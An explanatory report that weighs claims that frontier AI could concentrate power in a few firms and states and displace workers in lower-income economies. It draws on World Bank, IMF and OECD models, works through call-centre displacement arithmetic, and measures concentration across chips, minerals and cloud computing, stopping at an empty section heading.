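# Whether AI could concentrate power and displace workers in lower-income economies

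## The three claims and how lower-income economies earn their living

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models, and companies in only a few economies control the chips and data centres they run on. About 6.8 billion people live in lower-income economies, the countries that the World Bank classes as low- or middle-income. These include China, home to some of the leading AI companies, and 25 low-income countries, of which only Rwanda had published a national AI strategy by June 2026, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). Foreign companies build and sell the frontier AI available to most people in lower-income economies.

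The bank's economists call AI a historic opportunity for lower-income economies because it can supply some of the expertise they lack, such as medical diagnosis or farming advice. They also describe the grounds for a darker view, which consists of three claims. The concentration claim is that frontier AI could shift economic and political power to a few firms and states. The displacement claim is that AI could take work away from people in lower-income economies. The severity claim is that all this would be a catastrophe, though a sceptic might accept only that it would be a serious harm. Whether it would be a catastrophe depends on how many people would lose, how much they would lose, and whether they could recover.

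Each of these claims needs its own evidence, though people often make them together. If dozens of companies offered good open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, call centres in Manila might close without any AI company gaining much power, because customers could always switch to another supplier. Conversely, farmers and shopkeepers might keep their work while their government rents its weather forecasts, tax software and translation from two foreign companies, which could then dictate terms to the state. The severity claim could even rest on concentration alone, if that concentration led to lock-in, where people can no longer change the distribution of power they live under.

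### Economic and political power

Advanced AI chips show the difference between economic and political power. Economic power is the ability to set prices, wages and terms of access because others have few alternatives. A chipmaker with few rivals has this power, so it can charge well above its costs and choose which customers to serve first. Political power is the ability to make and enforce collective decisions over others. The United States has used it since 2018 to control exports of advanced chips. Companies must get government approval before selling to restricted buyers, so officials can block a sale that both parties want. These decisions affect people who have no vote in the United States.

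Chips are one link in the AI value chain, which runs from minerals, chips and data centres through models to applications. States can use other links in the same way, as China has done with export controls on rare earths. The World Bank sorts AI's effects on power into four relationships: between countries, between governments and corporations, between corporations and individuals, and between states and citizens. These categories are useful because power gained in one relationship can be used to gain power in another. A company with large profits can hire lobbyists, and a government can use subsidies and procurement to decide which company earns the profits. However, market dominance alone doesn't show that a firm governs anyone.

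### How people earn a living

Most work in lower-income economies is very different from the office jobs that dominate discussion of AI in rich countries. According to the World Bank, nearly 90 percent of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half are self-employed. Most of these small businesses are in farming, retail and hospitality. A woman who grows maize and sells part of it at a roadside stall might use a chatbot to get better prices or planting advice, but it can't weed her field.

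Much of this work is also informal. Our World in Data (2026) defines informal employment as work without formal arrangements, in law or in practice, and notes that such jobs often lack basic legal or social protection. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, puts the informal share of employment at 90.2 percent in low-income countries and 83.4 percent in lower-middle-income ones, according to a Macao News report on the agency's *Employment and Social Trends 2026*. Nearly 68 percent of workers in low-income countries live in extreme or moderate poverty.

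Given these figures, falling earnings and rising informality would be better signs of displacement than the unemployment rate. Where few people have unemployment insurance, someone who loses a salaried job can seldom afford to stay unemployed for long. She might sell phone credit or go back to the family farm, and the statistics would still count her as employed. Hiring matters as much as firing, because much of the harm could take the form of jobs that never open. The ILO projects that employment will grow by 3.1 percent this year in low-income countries, against 0.5 percent in upper-middle-income ones (Lennon, 2026, UN News). Economies with so many new workers must keep adding jobs just to keep the same share of people employed, and 27.9 percent of young people in low-income countries are already outside education, employment and training, according to Dawn's *Trade and AI cloud job outlook*.

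Lower-income economies also have a small formal sector that sells services abroad. It grew through offshoring, which means moving work to suppliers or affiliates in another country; bringing the work back is called reshoring. In the Philippines, business process outsourcing (call centres and back-office work for foreign clients) employs about 1.3 million people. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have set themselves up as regional exporters of services, in a part of the world where youth unemployment in some countries exceeds 25 to 30 percent. According to Altiorem's *World of work series*, which summarises the ILO's findings, jobs that depend on foreign demand tend to offer better wages and less informality, especially in lower-income economies. Most service export jobs involve working with words and numbers, at a keyboard or on the phone.

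Between 2006 and 2019, knowledge-intensive services such as information technology, finance and professional services provided 2 percent of Kenya's jobs and 19 percent of its economic growth. The World Bank uses the growth figure to argue that even narrow job losses could matter a great deal. Its *Kenya Country Economic Memorandum* (2023) adds that these services produced 14 percent of national output. Dividing 14 by 2 gives output per worker about seven times the national average.

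The Kenyan figure needs careful handling because it covers all knowledge-intensive services, whoever buys them. The World Bank's *Post COVID-19 recovery and economic transformation will be increasingly service sector led* reports that finance and insurance led the sector's job growth before the pandemic, and a bank in Nairobi with Kenyan depositors does not face the same threat as a call centre with American clients. Output per worker in finance includes profits as well as wages. The sector's share of past growth also does not show how AI would affect the sector. Kenyan firms that automated their own paperwork might cut staff and still add as much to national output as before, so the problem would be how income is distributed. Firms that lost their customers to foreign software would reduce national output, making the country poorer.

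### Five terms and one call-centre agent

Discussions of AI and work often conflate five things that don't always go together. The World Bank opens its chapter on jobs with Perlah, who answers calls from an American bank's customers at a call centre in the Philippines. Her job is a good example for distinguishing the five.

Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could technically do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it. Perlah helps people open accounts and sort out problems with their cards. Nearly all of that work is talking, reading, writing and looking things up, so her exposure was high before any AI software arrived.

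Adoption is the actual use of AI by people or firms. Perlah adopted AI when she started working with a tool that processes her conversations and suggests replies. Adoption can lag far behind exposure. In April 2025, an internet user in a high-income country was 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a low-income country, while exposure is only about three times as high in high-income countries. Adoption also varies in degree. In the bank's 2026 survey, about 20 percent of firms across India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand had recently used an AI chatbot, compared with 34 percent in the United States. For AI agents or automated workflows, the shares were 10 and 24 percent. These figures cover only formal firms with at least five workers, which leaves out the businesses where most people in the poorer countries earn their living.

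Augmentation means AI makes a worker more productive at a task she still does. Perlah's tool augments her when its suggestion saves her a search, but not when the suggestion is wrong and she discards it. Automation means AI does the task in place of a worker. If the bank let a voice agent handle card activations, it would have automated those calls, though Perlah might still take calls from angry customers.

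Displacement is the loss of jobs, hiring or hours because AI does the work, whether the AI is adopted at home or in a customer's country. Perlah could lose her job without her employer automating anything, if the bank installed a voice agent in the United States and let the Philippine contract lapse. A survey of Philippine firms' use of AI would not show the cause.

Augmentation can displace people too. In a hypothetical call centre, 1,000 agents each handle 50 calls a day. A tool that raises each agent's output to 55 calls lets about 909 agents do the same work. Whether the other 91 lose their jobs depends on demand. If cheaper calls lead the bank to offer phone support to more customers and volume rises by 10 percent, all 1,000 stay; if it rises by 20 percent, the centre has to hire. Economists who model jobs as bundles of tasks call this extra demand the productivity effect. They add a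 reinstatement effect, which comes from new tasks the technology creates, such as checking the voice agent's mistakes. The displacement claim is that in lower-income economies, more work will be lost than demand and new tasks bring back, and high exposure alone is not enough to show that.

### How loss of work and concentration of power connect

Losing work to AI could help concentrate power by reducing workers' bargaining power. Employees can bargain mainly because their employer needs them, and a voice agent that could do their job weakens their position even if nobody ever installs it. The likely result is a lower labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. Minniti and colleagues (2025), whose work the World Bank cites, found that for every doubling of AI innovation in a European region, the labour share there fell by 0.6 to 1.6 percent.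 This effect is modest, comes from rich economies, and reflects where companies invent AI more than where they use it. In low-income countries, most workers have no employer to bargain with, so a loss of bargaining power would mostly affect the minority in formal jobs and self-employed people who depend on one platform or buyer.

The state's tax base is another link, and probably a more important one where formal jobs are few. A formal employer can withhold income tax and social contributions from wages, while a street trader's earnings mostly escape both. Where nine workers in ten are informal, those taxes fall largely on the tenth, so closing a call centre would cost the treasury far more than the number of jobs lost suggests. Consumption taxes reduce the loss, since informal workers pay them when they buy taxed goods. But governments are also giving up revenue to attract AI investment,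 and the World Bank warns that generous incentives may strain public budgets. A poorer state has less to spend on regulators, its own computing capacity, or support for people who lose work, and it negotiates with foreign suppliers from a weaker position.

When the companies involved are foreign-owned, most of the gains from automation go abroad. If the American bank replaces its Philippine contractor with a voice agent, some of the money that used to pay wages in the Philippines goes to a software supplier, and the bank keeps the rest. The Philippines benefits little unless its people own shares in these companies or find other work that pays as well.

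Buying AI from abroad can still be a good deal. A shopkeeper who pays five dollars a month for advice that earns her fifty keeps most of the gain, even if a foreign company owns the model. But the price depends on how many suppliers compete, and this is where the concentration claim most affects the displacement claim. With many rival suppliers, lower-income economies might lose some export jobs and recover part of the loss through cheap tools for everyone else. If there are only two or three suppliers, they can raise their prices until they take most of what the tools are worth.

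### What frontier AI can do

Businesses already use AI to summarise and draft text, translate, analyse data, deal with customers and write software. Newer systems called AI agents plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal, using tools such as web search, whereas a chatbot answers one request at a time. According to the World Bank, AI rose from well below the best humans to parity with them in competition mathematics between 2021 and 2024, and passed human level on PhD-level science questions between 2023 and 2024. Test scores overstate how useful AI is in places unlike those that produced its training data. In Nigeria, for example, a medical tool trained on data from high-income countries recommended far too many laboratory tests because it had learned the norms of richer health systems. Most of the work AI does well is cognitive, so farm labourers and market traders face little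 immediate risk of displacement.

That protection may not last. Models are getting better at the tasks they already perform, so Perlah's clients may prefer a human for fewer calls. Between 2012 and 2023, the share of employment in lower-income economies rose in the most exposed sectors and fell in the least exposed, which means that workers have been moving towards the kind of work that AI does best. The largest uncertainty is AI's progress in physical work. The World Bank considers slow progress most likely, but it also models a breakthrough that lets AI do routine manual tasks, in which case more than half of all employment in lower-income economies would be exposed by 2035. If robots became able to do complex work, low wages would also be less of an advantage in manufacturing, and poor countries would find it harder to create factory jobs by exporting cheaply made goods.

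## Economic models of which countries gain and lose

Economists who model the next ten years mostly predict that every country will be richer with AI than without it, and that rich countries will gain the most. A few models predict that lower-income economies could become poorer in absolute terms. The predictions differ because of a few assumptions, mainly about how easily machines can substitute for workers, whether capital leaves poorer countries, what happens to the prices of their exports, and who collects the profits from AI.

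### Displacement, productivity and reinstatement

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built the model behind much of this work in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018) and *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). In their model, an economy produces its output by completing a range of tasks numbered from N − 1 to N. Machines do the tasks below a threshold, I, and people do those above it. Automation raises I, so machines take over the tasks just above the old threshold. New kinds of work raise N, which also removes the oldest tasks from the bottom of the range.

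The labour share is then:

labour share = 1 / [1 + ((1 − Γ) / Γ) × (r / w)^(1 − σ)]

Here Γ measures how much of production consists of tasks that people do. The cost of machines is r and the wage is w, each adjusted for productivity, and σ measures how easily producers can swap one task for another when prices change. If σ equals 1, the cost term disappears and Γ equals N − I, so the labour share is the fraction of tasks that people do.

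Suppose people do 60 percent of all tasks, and machines then take over tasks equal to 5 percent of the total. The labour share falls from 60 to 55 percent, which is the displacement effect. The productivity effect partly offsets this, because cheaper production raises total output and workers get their smaller share of a larger total. If the machines do those tasks for 30 percent less than the workers did, output rises by about 1.8 percent (before any extra investment) and total wages fall by nearly 7 percent. To keep total wages steady, output would have to rise by 9 percent, so the machines would have to cost less than a fifth of what the workers did. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines that replace workers but save little money "so-so" technologies. The reinstatement effect could also restore the labour share to 60 percent if new tasks for people equalled 5 percent of the total, but in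 the model new tasks need not arrive as fast as old ones disappear.

The basic model describes a single economy, where the same population bears the displacement and enjoys the productivity gain. With trade, the two can fall in different countries. When a voice agent replaces Perlah, the loss falls on the Philippines, while the savings and any new tasks may stay in the United States. A country that exports labour-intensive services could therefore suffer the displacement effect and get little of the productivity gain or the new tasks.

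### Adding tasks up to a national total

Acemoglu used the task model to make a forecast in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He estimated the gain in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, by multiplying the share of GDP that AI affects by the average cost saving on that share. *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), retraces his calculation. Exposed tasks account for about 20 percent of US wages, and he assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of that work within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. AI saves 27 percent of labour costs on those tasks, but wages make up only a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving is about 14.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a gain of 0.66 percent over the decade,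 or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) used the same equation and got 6.8 percent, about ten times Acemoglu's estimate. They assumed that AI could affect 60 percent of tasks, that using it would be profitable for half of those, and that it would save 40 percent of labour costs. Most of the gap comes from the share of all tasks that AI does, which is 30 percent in their estimate and 4.6 percent in Acemoglu's. His figure of 23 percent for the share of exposed tasks that are profitable to automate comes from a study of computer vision, which has different costs from a chatbot, and his exposure figure reflects what language models could do in 2023. Both are probably too low now, although slow adoption by firms could still keep the ten-year total small. *Miracle or Myth*, an OECD paper by Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), puts the gain between the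 two estimates, at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year.

### What happens when AI halves the labour in a phone call

National totals can hide large losses in a single industry. Imagine that AI halves the labour needed for each call at an export call centre, and that the price of a call also falls by half. How many agents the centre needs then depends on how many more calls its clients buy, which economists measure with the elasticity of demand. An elasticity of 0.5 means that a 1 percent fall in price raises the number of calls by about 0.5 percent. If the elasticity is ε, halving the price multiplies the number of calls by 2^ε, so:

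jobs after ÷ jobs before = 0.5 × 2^ε

If price and labour per call both halve and the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, calls rise by 41 percent and jobs fall by 29 percent. With an elasticity of 1.5, calls nearly triple and jobs rise by 41 percent. With an elasticity of 1, the number of jobs stays the same. Export earnings change in the same proportion as jobs because price and labour per call fall by the same proportion.

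The assumption that the price falls by half is generous. If wages are 60 percent of the centre's costs, halving the labour lowers the price by no more than 30 percent, even if the AI tool is free and clients get the whole saving. If the company that sells the tool charges as much as the centre saves on wages, the price doesn't fall at all. The table shows what happens to jobs in each case.

| Elasticity of demand | Price falls by 50% | Price falls by 30% | Price doesn't fall |
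|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −29% | −40% | −50% |
| 1.0 | 0% | −29% | −50% |
| 1.5 | +41% | −15% | −50% |

If the price falls by only 30 percent, the elasticity of demand must be about 1.9 for the centre to keep all its staff. If a dominant AI supplier keeps the whole saving, no elasticity is high enough.

The elasticity also depends on who else adopts the tool. If only centres in Manila have it, they can win clients from Bangalore and Cairo, so even a small price cut brings in a lot of work. Once every centre has it, the price cut only brings in calls that nobody would have paid for before. A centre that does not adopt the tool when its rivals do has to match their price with twice their labour. If the client automates the calls at home, demand for the centre's services disappears, whatever the elasticity.

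### Projections for whole countries

Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, extended Acemoglu's method to 76 economies and linked them through trade. For each industry in each country, they multiplied three numbers: the productivity gain on a task when a worker uses AI (set at 30 percent everywhere), the share of the industry's tasks that AI could speed up, and the rise over ten years in the share of firms that use AI. In an industry where AI could speed up half the tasks, a 40-percentage-point rise in adoption therefore raises productivity by 6 percent over the decade, and a 5-point rise by 0.75 percent.

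In these projections, AI adoption explains more of the difference between countries than the mix of industries does. A companion brief by the same economists, *Global trade linkages and the cross-country distribution of the gains from AI*, estimates that about 7 percent of Irish firms used AI intensively in their core business in 2024, compared with 0.2 percent of Mexican firms. The economists assumed that adoption in each country would grow from its current level along the path that computers and the internet took. They project that AI would then add between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points to annual growth in real income per head, with Mexico and Colombia near the bottom of the range and the United States, Switzerland and Luxembourg near the top. Over a decade, this would raise income by about 1 percent at the bottom and almost 10 percent at the top.

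Trade spreads some of the gains. When American firms use AI to produce software or financial services more cheaply, their foreign customers pay less, and this accounts for up to half of the total gain in the Latin American and central and eastern European members of the OECD. Filippucci and colleagues also modelled what would happen to each country if it alone did not adopt AI, and the median OECD member gained only 0.03 percentage points a year. Its consumers paid less for imports, but its companies lost sales to foreign rivals whose prices had fallen. The loss of competitiveness was especially large for exporters of office-type services and commodities.

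The method leaves out much of what the more pessimistic claims are about. Filippucci and colleagues hold employment constant as a share of the population, so nobody can lose a job to AI in their model. They also leave out reshoring. They don't model the companies that produce AI because they expect competition to pass the gains on to users through low prices, though they note that this might not happen if strong monopolies emerge. They publish results only for OECD and G20 members, which include India, Brazil and Mexico but not Kenya, the Philippines or any of the low-income countries, for which they made only rudimentary estimates.

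Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Global Productivity Divide*, looked at low- and lower-middle-income countries directly, though mostly without calculating totals. They mainly argue that when a forecast multiplies several factors, a missing one can wipe out the gain. For example, a household without electricity won't use AI at all. They cite projected gains as low as 0.05 to 0.3 percentage points a year for countries where the conditions for adoption are weak, and expect growth in countries far from the technological frontier to depend mainly on other technologies over the next decade. They think a young workforce and learning from trading partners would help, but probably not enough to make up for poor schooling, expensive tools and unreliable infrastructure.

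Cerutti and colleagues used the IMF's model of the world economy, which also covers investment, interest rates and exchange rates. They started with a productivity gain for one benchmark country and scaled it for each region by exposure to AI and an index of preparedness, which combines digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. The table gives each region's preparedness score and how much higher its GDP is after ten years than it would be without AI, under high and low assumptions about AI's effect on productivity.

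| Region | Preparedness | GDP gain, high case | GDP gain, low case |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.77 | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 0.73 | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 0.68 | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 0.64 | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies, mainly Latin America, Middle East and Africa | 0.50 | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging economies, mainly Asia | 0.50 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries (IMF grouping) | 0.35 | 2.7% | 0.9% |
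| Rest of the world | 0.35 (assumed) | 2.2% | 0.7% |

Cerutti and colleagues conclude that the gain in advanced economies could be more than double that in low-income countries. In these figures, the American gain is twice that of the low-income group, and the European gain is about 1.6 times as large. The figures fit the conclusion better if the rest-of-the-world group also counts as low-income, and there is a good case for including it. The IMF's low-income group consists of eight countries, including Nigeria, Bangladesh and Cambodia, that the World Bank classes as lower-middle-income. The poorest countries, such as Malawi, are in the rest-of-the-world group, which gains least.

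These percentages apply to very different incomes. An economy that produces $1,000 per person would gain $27 from a 2.7 percent rise, while one that produces $80,000 would gain $4,320 from a 5.4 percent rise. The gap between the two would widen, but the poorer country would still be better off than without AI.

Differences in preparedness and exposure produce most of the gap. In services that countries don't trade, such as schools and shops, the formula gives low-income countries about a third of the American productivity gain. The gap in GDP is smaller, probably because the model adds investment and cheaper imports. Cerutti and colleagues represented restrictions on chips and other AI technology by halving the productivity gain of all lower-income regions except China. Those regions lost about one percentage point of GDP on average, and the American gain became more than three times that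 of low-income countries. Emerging economies lost more than low-income ones because their gains had been larger. Raising each country's preparedness to the best level in its group narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

The model can't test the displacement claim, because it assumes no unemployment and lets workers move freely between industries at the same wage. It also has no foreign ownership, so profits can't leave a country through foreign-owned firms. Every region gains, which is unsurprising given these assumptions and a productivity boost for everyone. The results are useful for comparing regions, but they are weak evidence that nobody will end up worse off.

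### Capital flows and export prices

In *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (2022), Cristian Alonso, Andrew Berg and colleagues, also at the IMF, modelled machines as competing directly with workers. The two countries in their model differ only in general productivity. "Robots" means any capital that closely replaces labour, including software, and the AI revolution makes them more productive. The richer country has higher wages, so its firms already use more robots and benefit more from the improvement. For example, if robots account for 10 percent of costs in the rich country and 2 percent in the poor one, halving the cost of what robots do cuts total costs by 5 percent in the rich country and 1 percent in the poor one.

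In the model, the poorer country's GDP falls for a time before recovering, but only if capital can cross borders. Better robots raise the return on the buildings, power supply and other equipment used with them, most of all in the rich country, so investors move their money there. This leaves the poorer country with less capital for each worker.

Alonso and colleagues also considered robots that replace only unskilled workers. In this case, the poorer country can lose permanently because its terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to its imports, get worse. Suppose a country sells 100 shirts to buy one machine tool. If robots elsewhere halve the price of shirts and the price of the machine tool stays the same, the country has to sell 200 shirts. It would be poorer even if it made shirts as efficiently as before. This result depends on the country selling the goods that robots make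 cheaper, and a country that mainly buys those goods would gain.

Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021) that AI could reverse the gains developing countries have made over the past half century by joining the world economy. Those countries mostly sell labour and natural resources, and new technology may reduce demand for both. AI also tends to produce markets in which a few companies, mainly in rich countries, take most of the profits. A government can tax its own winners to compensate the losers, but there is no comparable way to do this between countries, so Korinek and Stiglitz want changes in global economic governance as well as in domestic policy. Their argument depends on AI reducing demand for natural resources as well as labour, and on profits staying where the companies are. They do not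 estimate how large the losses would be.

In the model by Cerutti and colleagues, by contrast, AI leads the United States to send slightly more capital abroad or borrow slightly less. AI greatly raises productivity in American services that don't cross borders, such as education and healthcare. These services become cheaper, so the US price level falls relative to other countries and the dollar weakens in real terms. American exports become more competitive and the trade balance improves, though higher investment at home partly offsets this. The two IMF models give opposite directions for capital flows. Alonso and colleagues treat AI as a new kind of capital that attracts more investment, whereas Cerutti and colleagues treat it as a general rise in productivity that is large in local services. Even the outcome in Cerutti and colleagues' model would hurt exporters in lower-income economies,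 who would face cheaper American competitors.

Neither model has been tested against data on AI investment across countries. Participants at a December 2025 workshop held by the IMF and the University of Virginia expected capital to move towards countries with reliable energy, clear regulation and skilled workers. They also expected cheaper robots to bring some factory work back to rich countries, but these were informed opinions without new estimates (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026, *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*).

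Higher interest rates could also hurt poorer countries well before AI raises output. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue in a 2025 paper, cited by Barhoumi and colleagues, that investors who expect very fast growth may demand higher interest rates now. A government with large debts would then pay more to borrow while waiting for the growth. Current rates give little sign that investors expect such fast growth.

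### Cheap expertise where experts are scarce

The strongest reason to think these projections are too pessimistic about lower-income economies is that AI may be worth more where experts are rare. Software that answers legal questions competes with lawyers in a rich country, but people in a village without a lawyer often have no other way to get an answer, so even mediocre software could be an improvement. The same applies to diagnosing a sick child or a diseased crop. Filippucci and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming the same 30 percent gain on a task in every country, and Cerutti and colleagues assume the opposite pattern, with smaller productivity gains in less prepared countries.

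Barhoumi and colleagues summarise a distinction by David Autor and Neil Thompson (2025) that helps explain who would benefit, between automating the expert parts of a job and automating the simple parts. Satellite navigation automated the expert part of driving a taxi, knowing the streets. More people could then do the job, so employment rose while wages stagnated or fell. Spell-checking software automated a simple part of proofreading and left the harder work, so the remaining proofreaders earned more but there were fewer of them. If AI does for primary healthcare what navigation did for taxis, a country with few doctors could quickly train many more health workers. Their pay might be low compared with a doctor's but could still be much higher than what they earned before, and their patients would gain too.

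Much of who gains depends on whether AI can do a whole job by itself. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs, 2025) models firms in which less knowledgeable workers handle routine problems and pass difficult ones to experts. In this model, AI that can only assist people mainly benefits the least knowledgeable workers, because it gives them help they used to get from experts. AI that works autonomously mainly benefits the most knowledgeable, although it leads to higher total output than AI that only assists. Lower-income economies have fewer highly educated workers, so if the result carries over from people to countries, they would do relatively better with AI assistants than with the autonomous agents that companies are now trying to build.

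Cheap expertise would have to be very valuable to outweigh slow adoption. In the three-number formula, if AI could speed up the same share of tasks in two countries, one where adoption rises by 5 points would need a task gain of 240 percent to match one where adoption rises by 40 points and the gain is 30 percent. The average worker using AI would have to produce more than three times as much on those tasks. This might happen for some kinds of medical or farming advice but seems unlikely across a whole economy. Chaar and colleagues found no clear evidence that task-level gains differ between richer and poorer countries. The advice also has to be right, and the Nigerian medical tool that ordered too many laboratory tests shows how expertise from rich countries can go wrong elsewhere.

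### If AI could do almost all work

Most of the models so far assume that people keep doing most tasks, but participants in the IMF workshop considered a scenario in which AI could do a wide range of mental and manual work by the early 2030s and spread quickly with little resistance. They expected large job losses, a few AI companies with great economic power, and capital leaving countries without the energy or infrastructure to use AI. They still expected lower-income economies to grow, though less than rich ones. Rich countries would probably also want fewer migrant workers, which would cut the money migrants send home.

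Charles Jones (2025) shows that if tasks are hard to substitute for one another, the ones that machines can't do become bottlenecks, so enormous productivity gains elsewhere may add only modestly to total output. Konrad Kording and Ioana Marinescu (2025) divide the economy into an "intelligence" sector, where people can work remotely, and a "physical" sector, where they must be present. As AI takes over intelligence work, workers move into the physical sector. According to Barhoumi and colleagues, wages in this model may rise at first and then fall if too many workers share a fixed amount of land and equipment.

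Most people in low-income countries already do physical work with very little equipment, and former office workers joining them would push earnings down further. But if AI made cognitive work cheap while food, minerals and other physical goods remained scarce, the prices of those goods would rise relative to software, and the terms of trade of countries that export them would improve. Korinek and Stiglitz expect those terms of trade to worsen because they assume that AI will also reduce the need for natural resources. Nobody knows yet which effect would be larger, and the answer would differ between a copper exporter like Zambia and a clothing exporter like Bangladesh.

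Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) models the extreme case in which computing power can do all economically valuable work. Machines take over every task that could otherwise hold back growth, and wages move towards the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. People could still work, and their wages need not be low, because the labour share falls towards zero mainly through growth in the rest of the economy.

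Low wages would give workers some protection in such a world, but only for a while. An employer would have no reason to replace a farm labourer who earns three dollars a day with a robot that costs ten dollars a day. Workers in export services, who earn more and work on computers, would probably lose their jobs long before farm labourers did. People could also go on farming, building and trading with one another as they did before AI, unless investors moved the capital they needed elsewhere or bought the land for a more profitable use. The flow of capital from poor to rich countries in Alonso and colleagues' model would matter most here.

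If nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of machines, a country's income will depend on what its people own. A country with copper or good farmland would still have something to sell, and one whose citizens or government owned shares in AI companies or data centres would get part of the profits. A country with none of these would depend on whatever wages remained and on transfers from abroad. Ownership hardly matters in the ten-year projections, because they leave out either AI producers or foreign ownership.

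## Records of who builds, owns and controls AI

How much of AI's profit reaches lower-income economies depends partly on who owns the AI value chain today. By the usual measure, the most concentrated parts of the chain are the machines, components and refined minerals used to make chips. Models are among the least concentrated parts, although most public debate about concentration is about the companies that build them.

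Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of every supplier's percentage share of a market. A market split equally among four companies scores 2,500 (4 × 25²), and a monopoly scores 10,000. US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for most of the chain. The table shows his figures, plus two (marked with an asterisk) calculated from the shares he gives.

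| Market | Share measured by | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | company | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |
| Gallium production | country | China, 99% | 9,804 |
| Rare-earth processing | country | China, 90% | 8,100 |
| Advanced chip packaging | company | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| AI accelerators (chips specialised for AI) | company | one company, 86% | at least 7,396* |
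| High-bandwidth memory | company | one company, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Models released in 2025 | country | China, 48% | at least 4,040* |
| Chip design software | company | three companies, 74% | 2,030 |
| Cloud computing | company | three companies, 63% | 1,410 |
| Use of models on one platform, OpenRouter | company | one company, 19% | about 1,150 |

Company shares and country shares are evidence of different kinds of power. ASML's monopoly gives it economic power because chipmakers have no other supplier. China's share of gallium is spread across producers that may compete hard on price, but it gives Beijing political power because one government can decide whether any of them may export. Many companies also compete to sell AI models, but nearly all of them are under US or Chinese jurisdiction.

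### Chips and the minerals behind them

Chipmaking has enormous fixed costs. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and each one costs at least $220 million, according to the World Bank. Only a company that sells huge numbers of chips can spread that cost enough to compete. Chipmakers also improve with practice, so a newcomer would have higher costs than the leaders even if it bought the same machines. Customers also have a reason to stay with their current supplier, because their engineers would have to adapt their software to another company's chips.

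Nvidia, the leading American AI chip company, had 90 percent of the market for graphics processors in 2023, according to *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a brief from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Akimitsu's figure of 86 percent comes from analysts' estimates for a differently defined market, so the two numbers don't show that Nvidia's share is falling. Nvidia does have more rivals than before. Alibaba, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft are investing in their own chips, and Alphabet's Google now sells its chips to other data-centre operators. This competition could lower prices. But chip designers still need a manufacturer, and Taiwan does 92 percent of the most advanced fabrication.

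Minerals are different because the concentration of their supply has little to do with geology. Akimitsu found that reserves are less concentrated than mining, and mining less than refining. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, for instance, while China refines 79 percent of it. Gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, which many countries have in abundance. Other countries could therefore build their own refineries, though this would take years and they would have to compete with established Chinese producers.

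A country that dominates a mineral gains little power from raising its price. If gallium makes up a tenth of 1 percent of a chip's cost, a tenfold rise in its price adds less than 1 percent to the cost of the chip. But a factory without gallium can't make the chip, so the country's power comes from being able to refuse to sell. This is why governments use these minerals as leverage in disputes.

### Cloud computing

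Most organisations that use AI rent the computers it runs on. Amazon had 26 percent of the world market for cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). A year earlier, Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) reported 29 percent for Amazon, 20 percent for Microsoft and 13 percent for Google. Akimitsu's index of 1,410 is the sum of the squares of the 2025 shares. The 2026 shares give 1,293.

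The three companies' combined share has changed little in Synergy's figures, from 61 percent in 2023 to 63 percent in 2025 and back to 61 percent in 2026. The OECD cites a share of 74 percent for 2023, and comparing that with Synergy's latest figure would give the false impression of a sharp fall. Synergy's figures also cover all cloud services, and AI accounts for only about a third of the total, so the market for AI computing alone could be either more or less concentrated.

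The newest entrants to the top ten cloud providers include companies that build AI models. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, has 3 percent of the cloud market and Anthropic has 2 percent, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026). Working at several levels of a supply chain is called vertical integration, and it can lower prices. If a chip company, a cloud company and a model company each add 20 percent to their costs, the customer pays 73 percent more than the product cost to make, compared with 20 percent more if a single company does all three and adds its markup once. However, an integrated company can refuse to supply its rivals, or bundle its products so that customers can't buy one without the others. A newcomer may then have to enter at several levels at once.

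World shares can also hide how little choice some places have. A hospital in a small country may have only one provider that has a data centre close enough or is willing to store patient records under local law. Moving those records and rewriting the software that uses them would be expensive even if a second provider arrived.

### Models and applications

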